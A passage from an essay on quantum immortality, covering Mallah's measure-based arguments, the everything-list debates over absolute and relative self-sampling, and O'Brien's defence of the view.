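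He also argues that a constant measure would make our own existence surprising. Even shortly after the Big Bang, the wavefunction gave every possible brain a slight amplitude. A disordered brain had about as much measure then as one like ours, and there were vastly more kinds of disordered brain. If a person's measure could never change, disordered brains would still have almost all of the total measure today.

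These are good objections to the idea that consciousness moves into the surviving branches. But Mallah admits that he is reconstructing what Tappenden must have meant. Someone could agree that the measure falls by half and still care only about what their living successors experience. Mallah's only answer to that person is his claim about what people actually want.

### Is one successor enough?

Members of the everything-list debated the preprint with Mallah soon after it appeared. The mathematician Standish (2009), in *KevinTryon: Jacques Mallah*, called it disappointing and thought it failed to explain how measure, probability and the "amount of consciousness" were related. Another member, Quentin Anciaux, argued that a person needs only one successor, because if the measure never falls to zero, there is always a next moment, and it feels as real as any other. Mallah agreed about the feeling,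 writing that measure "affects how common an observation is, not what it feels like".

In the same thread, Stathis Papaioannou reduced the disagreement to a simple case. Two computers run the same simulation of one minute of a person's life, and then only one of them runs the next minute. Papaioannou held that the person in the first minute should expect to experience the second with certainty, even if the first minute had 10¹⁰⁰ times the measure of the second. Mallah replied that whether the person continues depends on how we define a person, but that on any definition the first minute contains twice as much consciousness as the second.

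Papaioannou then imagined that someone makes extra copies of him during the day and switches them off when he goes to sleep. Mallah answered that a copy going to bed wouldn't know whether it was an extra, and would probably not be around the next day. Papaioannou responded that if he turned out to be an extra and the original woke up, he would have survived.

Mallah's answer is awkward for someone who thinks that identity over time is not fundamental, because it follows one particular copy through the night. He can make the same point without following anyone, since fewer people wake up than went to bed, and leaving the copies running would have produced more conscious life than switching them off, whether or not Papaioannou "survives".

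Turchin accepts for the sake of argument that measure matters, but claims that forgetting can restore it. Suppose two women have identical minds except that one remembers a green cup and the other a yellow one. If both forget the colour, they have the same mind, and Turchin says that its measure has doubled. If one of them then died, the measure would only return to its earlier level. Each forgotten bit doubles the measure again, so in the LessWrong discussion he calculates that forgetting 100 bits would multiply it by about 10³⁰. That would more than make up for the loss from even ninety runs of the experiment.

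The calculation is right for the measure of one exact state of mind, but Mallah's formula adds up everyone's measure. There are still two women after they forget the colour. If one dies, half of their combined conscious life is gone, whether or not their memories match. Turchin himself calls it absurd to gain a larger share of the universe by destroying one's memories. He also doubts that the merging works for quantum branches, and thinks it may apply only to separate copies in a very large universe.

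O'Brien's *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* (2025), accepted for publication in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, offers a more careful defence. The paper does not discuss Mallah. It addresses supporters of many worlds, such as Papineau, Wallace and the physicist Sean Carroll, who reject quantum immortality and want to add as little as possible to the physical wavefunction. O'Brien considers only deaths that involve no delay, such as those caused by vacuum decay, in which a bubble of lower-energy space would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path before anyone could see it coming.

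Papineau compared two rules for rational choice: consider all future branches, or consider only those that contain a living successor. He preferred the first because it agrees with ordinary thinking. O'Brien replies that many worlds is radical enough that it might well change how we should make decisions. O'Brien also narrows the second rule to cover only the value a person gets from their own experiences, which leaves room to care about the bereaved. The narrowed rule leaves a fatal branch out of the calculation instead of counting it as an outcome worth zero, just as futures without children are irrelevant to what home one could give a child.

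O'Brien argues that a critic can prove this rule mistaken only by accepting one of two further facts. The first is a hidden fact about identity, that two people already existed before the split, each bound for a different outcome. The second is an objective fact about which utility functions are rational. Someone who believes in little beyond the wavefunction would not want to add either. Wallace's proof of the Born rule cannot settle the matter, because it takes a set of rewards as given, and the dispute is over whether oblivion belongs in that set.

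Mallah makes neither addition. He denies that identity over time is fundamental, and he concedes that no utility function is incorrect. That leaves him close to O'Brien's conclusion that there is no fact of the matter without one of these additions, but they still disagree about what people would value after thinking it through.

O'Brien's evidence is a story about a future society that relies on a new kind of fusion reactor. After the reactors have run for more than twenty years, physicists discover that they should be causing vacuum decay so often that everyone ought to expect to be destroyed within five minutes. The scientists conclude that many worlds is true and that they have seen only the branches that were spared. People are terrified at first, but they cannot sustain the terror, and a new generation grows up expecting to survive. O'Brien argues that belief in quantum immortality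 is therefore the attitude people could live with.

But the story follows only the survivors, who would become calm whether or not anything valuable had been lost. Even if the reactors only halved the measure every five minutes, they would halve it about 2.1 million times in twenty years. By Mallah's sum, almost all of the conscious life that could have existed would be gone, and no survivor would have noticed. O'Brien anticipates the objection that the survivors cannot judge this, and replies that if there is no objective truth here, they cannot be mistaken. But then the people in the story who want to shut the reactors down cannot be mistaken either.

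The story also depends on the scientists treating their long survival as evidence for many worlds, an inference Mallah rejects in all but the most extreme cases.

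## What do our ordinary ages, or a survivor's luck, show?

To test a theory against an observation, Mallah asks what share of all observers would make that observation if the theory were true. If the share is larger under many worlds than under a single world, anyone who makes the observation has evidence for many worlds. Mallah uses these shares, which are effective probabilities, in Bayes's rule like ordinary probabilities. He justifies this by arguing that if everyone reasons this way, most of the measure will belong to people who reach the right answer.

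### What a survivor learns

Tegmark claimed that an experimenter who survives many runs of quantum suicide gains strong evidence for many worlds, although bystanders do not. In a single world, such luck would be very unlikely.

Mallah replies that a survivor learns nothing about which theory is true. In Mallah's example, 200 of 10 billion people try the experiment once. In a single world, about 100 of them survive. Under many worlds, half of the 200 people's measure remains, which is the same share of the total. The effective probability of being a survivor is therefore about 100 in 10 billion under either theory. Mallah had made the same argument in April 1999 about living to the year 2100. Anyone who did would just have been lucky, because people that old are no more common under many worlds.

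Mallah allows an exception for someone who was the only observer ever to exist, survived many runs and then lived for a long time. Such a survivor would probably not exist in a single world but would always exist under many worlds.

The long life afterwards matters because the observer's earlier life exists under both theories. Ten runs give a 1 in 1,024 chance of survival. If a survivor lives as long after the experiment as before it, then under many worlds 1/1,025 of the observer's total measure comes after the experiment. In a single world the average share is 1/2,048, since the chance of surviving is 1/1,024 and half of a survivor's life comes afterwards. The evidence therefore favours many worlds by a factor of only about two. If the survivor lives 1,000 times as long after the experiment as before it, the factor rises to about 500. Mallah says that another run would be a mistake even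 then.

The argument from fine-tuning looks similar, but Mallah accepts it. The constants of physics seem to be suited to life. If there is only one universe, the chance that any observers exist is just the tiny chance that its constants suit life. If there are enough universes with different constants, some will suit life, and every observer will live in one of those. This differs from quantum suicide because unsuitable constants leave no observers at all, while the death of the experimenter leaves billions of bystanders. Mallah noted in 1999 that fine-tuning supports other universes in general, which need not be quantum branches. The physicist Lee Smolin, for example, proposed that black holes produce new universes, but argued against many worlds.

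### The argument from age

Mallah applies the same test to our ages. He counts observer-moments, each of which is one observer's experience at one moment. If people lived forever at undiminished measure, almost all observer-moments would belong to the extremely old. Mallah takes our ordinary ages as evidence that we are not immortal.

Suppose we start with even odds between an ordinary life of 100 years and a life of 10,000 years. If the long life is real, only 1% of its moments fall within the first 100 years. If the short life is real, all of them do. For someone who finds themselves under 100, the probability of the long life is therefore

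(0.5 × 0.01) / (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.0099,

or about 1%. For a life of a million years, the probability falls to 0.01%, and for an endless life it is zero.

This calculation doesn't involve quantum mechanics, so it counts equally against any other endless afterlife. It also cannot show by itself that many worlds would not make us immortal, because, as Mallah acknowledges, someone could conclude instead that it would have and that our ordinary ages prove the theory false. His separate argument that measure falls with each death blocks this conclusion.

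One objection is that even an endless life begins with a stretch of ordinary ages, and anyone who used the argument then would be wrong. Mallah agrees, but says that the effective probability of being one of those people would be zero. He compares it to the chance of picking exactly π when choosing a random number between 0 and 10. He says that a method that fails with probability zero is more reliable than any theory in physics.

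The argument allows some copy of a person to be alive at every future date. Suppose someone has full measure for 80 years, and the measure then halves each year. The later years add 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or one full year's worth of measure. The first 80 years therefore make up 80/81 of the total, almost 99%, so this person should expect to find themselves at an ordinary age.

The measure has to shrink fast enough with age. If it were 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on in successive years, its sum would grow without limit, and the very old would dominate again. A constant yearly risk of death is enough to keep the sum finite.

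Tegmark acknowledged the force of the argument, writing that if the case for immortality were flawless, "I should expect to be the oldest guy on the planet", which would severely discredit many worlds. He avoided that conclusion by arguing that awareness fades gradually, which he thought would make the end no more dramatic than the death of an amoeba. Mallah asked why it would matter if the amoeba vanished completely, or were somebody else, since it has no effect on the fully conscious copies.

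Orzel (2011), in *You Will Never Die*, also rejects Tegmark's appeal to gradual decline, but draws the opposite conclusion. Gradual decline results from vastly many quantum events, so there should be a branch in which my mind never fades while everyone else's does. Orzel argues that anyone who accepts the reasoning behind quantum suicide has no good reason to reject immortality. Mallah can grant that this branch exists, because it belongs to his dwindling tail.

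### The debate of February 2009

In the everything-list discussion of Mallah's preprint, Standish objected that the argument from age also predicts that we should be "neonatal infants". A person keeps splitting into different versions while growing up, so any one version at 30 has much less measure than one at 4.

Mallah answered with a point that Saibal Mitra had made on the list in 2003. If a person splits into N versions, each has on average 1/N of the original measure, and together they still have all of it. A given adult state has less measure than a given childhood state, but there are correspondingly more adult states.

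Stathis Papaioannou pointed out that some children die before they grow up, so 4-year-olds are more common than 30-year-olds. Mallah replied that the effect is small. If 10% die between those ages, someone who must be either 4 or 30 has a 47% chance of being 30. Adulthood also lasts longer than childhood, so most people should expect to be adults. He suggested looking at a cross-section of the population, which has some children, more adults and almost nobody who is extremely old.

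Standish conceded part of the argument. He had called the prediction about infants a *reductio ad absurdum* in his book, but on 10 February he wrote that Mallah had convinced him that measure might fall slowly enough over the first 80 years for the objection to be "overegged". He added that high infant mortality might not count either if babies are not conscious until their second year. He kept his main objection, to the kind of sampling the argument uses.

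George Levy questioned whether measure falls with age. He suggested that it might grow, because entropy and the number of states a person can reach both increase over time. Mallah replied that measure would then favour high-entropy outcomes, in conflict with the Born rule, and we would see unstable nuclei decay much faster than the rule predicts. This is a good answer, because the standard calculations of half-lives are accurate.

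Jesse Mazer asked which theory of mind the debate assumed. If the only facts are physical, there may be no further fact about which experience a person will have next. But Chalmers holds that extra laws connect brains to conscious experience. Such laws might set objective odds for each possible next experience, and might guarantee a next experience whenever a suitable brain exists somewhere. Mallah rejects Chalmers's view, arguing that if experiences had no influence on our thoughts and words, they would give us no reason to believe we had them. He added that the argument from age should work under any theory of mind. That is true if we may treat our present moment as typical, which his critics denied.

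### Absolute and relative self-sampling

Quentin Anciaux argued that his next moment would continue from his present one and include the same memories. It would not be a moment of Napoleon's life, even if Napoleon at 30 had 10³⁰ times the measure of any moment in Anciaux's.

The list had names for these two ways of reasoning. *Absolute self-sampling* means reasoning as if one's present moment were drawn from all observer-moments in proportion to their measure. *Relative self-sampling* means reasoning only about which moment comes next, among those that continue the present one.

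The dispute went back to 1999. That April, Bostrom told the list about his Self-Sampling Assumption, which says we should reason as if we were a random sample from all observers. On 18 May another member, apparently Hal Finney, proposed a "strong" version that samples moments of observation instead of whole lives. Under this version, if a person sits on a bomb, presses the button and survives, the moment afterwards may be much less probable than the moment before. By 1 June Wei Dai was crediting the strong version to "Hal and Nick", according to Finney's reply, and Bostrom later included it in Chapter 10 of *Anthropic Bias*.

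By the end of August, members were arguing over the absolute and relative versions of self-sampling. As Standish (1999) quoted him, Mallah called the absolute version a tautology and the relative one an error, and said he used the terms only because others insisted. He also claimed that the relative version keeps a person's measure constant, which would make their expected age infinite.

In October, Mallah defined the absolute version by a formula in which the probability of observing Y, given X, is the measure of observations with both X and Y divided by the measure of observations with X. He then imagined that he and a man called Joe can each see both ages. If both men have the same distribution of lifespans, Mallah is as likely to find himself very old as to find Joe very old.

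Standish replied that the two cases are not symmetrical, because Mallah can outlive Joe and see that Joe has died, but cannot see that he himself has died. For Standish, the proper counterpart of Mallah finding himself old is Joe finding himself old. In November he added that absolute measure is irrelevant to what people observe about themselves. By July 2000, he thought the two camps were answering different questions, and that absolute self-sampling was appropriate for some of them but not for the question of how old one should expect to find oneself.

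Bostrom stayed out of the quarrel, but he told Mallah that if many worlds is true, wanting something should mean wanting it to happen in branches with high amplitude. With that change, he said, we can carry on "as if nothing had happened".

The argument from age does not work for someone who accepts only relative self-sampling. Whether life lasts 80 years or forever, a 40-year-old has passed through 39 and reached 40, and will still be 40 at the next moment. Being 40 is therefore equally probable under both theories, so it does not change the odds between them.

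The same choice determines what a survivor of quantum suicide learns. Under relative self-sampling, survival has probability 1 if many worlds is true and 1/2 if it is false, so each run survived doubles the odds in favour of many worlds, and ten runs multiply them by 1,024. Tegmark's claim follows from this reasoning, as does the inference that *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* calls the "retrospective case".

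Relative self-sampling handles ordinary quantum experiments well. Brent Meeker pointed out in 2009 that physicists already calculate probabilities from the present state and rescale them to add up to one. In his last message to the thread, on 14 February, Mallah argued that this procedure works because people in branches with higher amplitude have more measure.

Relative self-sampling does less well when people don't know which moment they are in. Papaioannou's simulation runs on two computers for the first minute and on one for the second. Mallah asked what the person inside should bet before looking at the clock. Since the first minute has twice the measure, he put the probability of being in it at 2/3. Papaioannou replied that he does look at the clock. But that doesn't give odds for someone who hasn't looked, and relative self-sampling alone can't provide them, because it starts from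 a known present.

Standish's version partly fills the gap. As Standish explained it in 2005, the moment of birth is an absolute sample and everything after it is relative. This protects quantum immortality from the argument from age, but it still gives people who have lost track of their age no way to estimate it.

### The exchange of September 2019

The list returned to the subject ten years later. Bruce Kellett first argued that if quantum immortality were true, we should see a few people aged 200 or 300. This does not follow, because quantum immortality predicts that people observe their own survival but see others die at the usual rate. Kellett then agreed with another member that the better argument is that each of us should be much older than anyone we know. Kellett also wrote that Mallah's argument "has not been satisfactorily rebutted".

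Kellett reasoned that someone who lives to 1,000 spends more years above the age of 100 than below it. Jason Resch objected that this treats every year as equally likely and ignores the falling measure of the surviving copies. In Papaioannou's extreme example, a person has 10¹⁰⁰ copies until the age of 100, when all but one die, and the last lives to 1,000. Copies who didn't know their age should guess that they were under 100, but in Papaioannou's view, each of them could also be certain of living to 1,000.

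Kellett replied that Papaioannou was in effect assuming a soul that enters one copy at random. If every copy is equally "you", and one always survives, then you always survive and will spend most of your life very old. But this argument counts the later years once, however few copies live through them, whereas Mallah's method counts the years lived by each copy. By that count, the years after age 100 make up 900 out of about 10¹⁰² years of life.

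Papaioannou's example is a good answer to the argument from age because it predicts ordinary ages even under absolute self-sampling. In it, as in Mallah's own account, measure dwindles at great ages. Mallah's argument refutes the view that survivors keep their full measure. He says in his preprint that believers in quantum immortality in effect assume this, but Papaioannou and Anciaux accepted that the measure shrinks and held that one living successor is enough. We cannot tell from our ages whether they are right.

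Resch also argued that the very old might not know their age, because many worlds does not guarantee that memories last, and knowing that one had lived for infinitely many years would require an infinitely large brain. Another member answered that people don't need to remember 80 years to know they are 80, only their birthday.

Mazer had reached a similar idea in 2005 by accepting both kinds of self-sampling. He pictured each observer-moment as a tank of water, with pumps moving water between tanks. The amount of water in a tank represents the moment's absolute probability, and the flows out of it give the odds of what comes next. The water can keep flowing forever even if very little of it is in the tanks for moments that include memories of great age. Mazer called the result "immortality with amnesia". A dying person's experience might become simpler and simpler, then grow complex again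 as the experience of someone else, who remembers nothing of the earlier life.

This is consistent with our ordinary ages, but it leaves out much of what people want from immortality. Anciaux, who defended quantum immortality against Mallah in 2009, equated personal identity with memory, so by his standard someone who wakes up without the memories is a new person.
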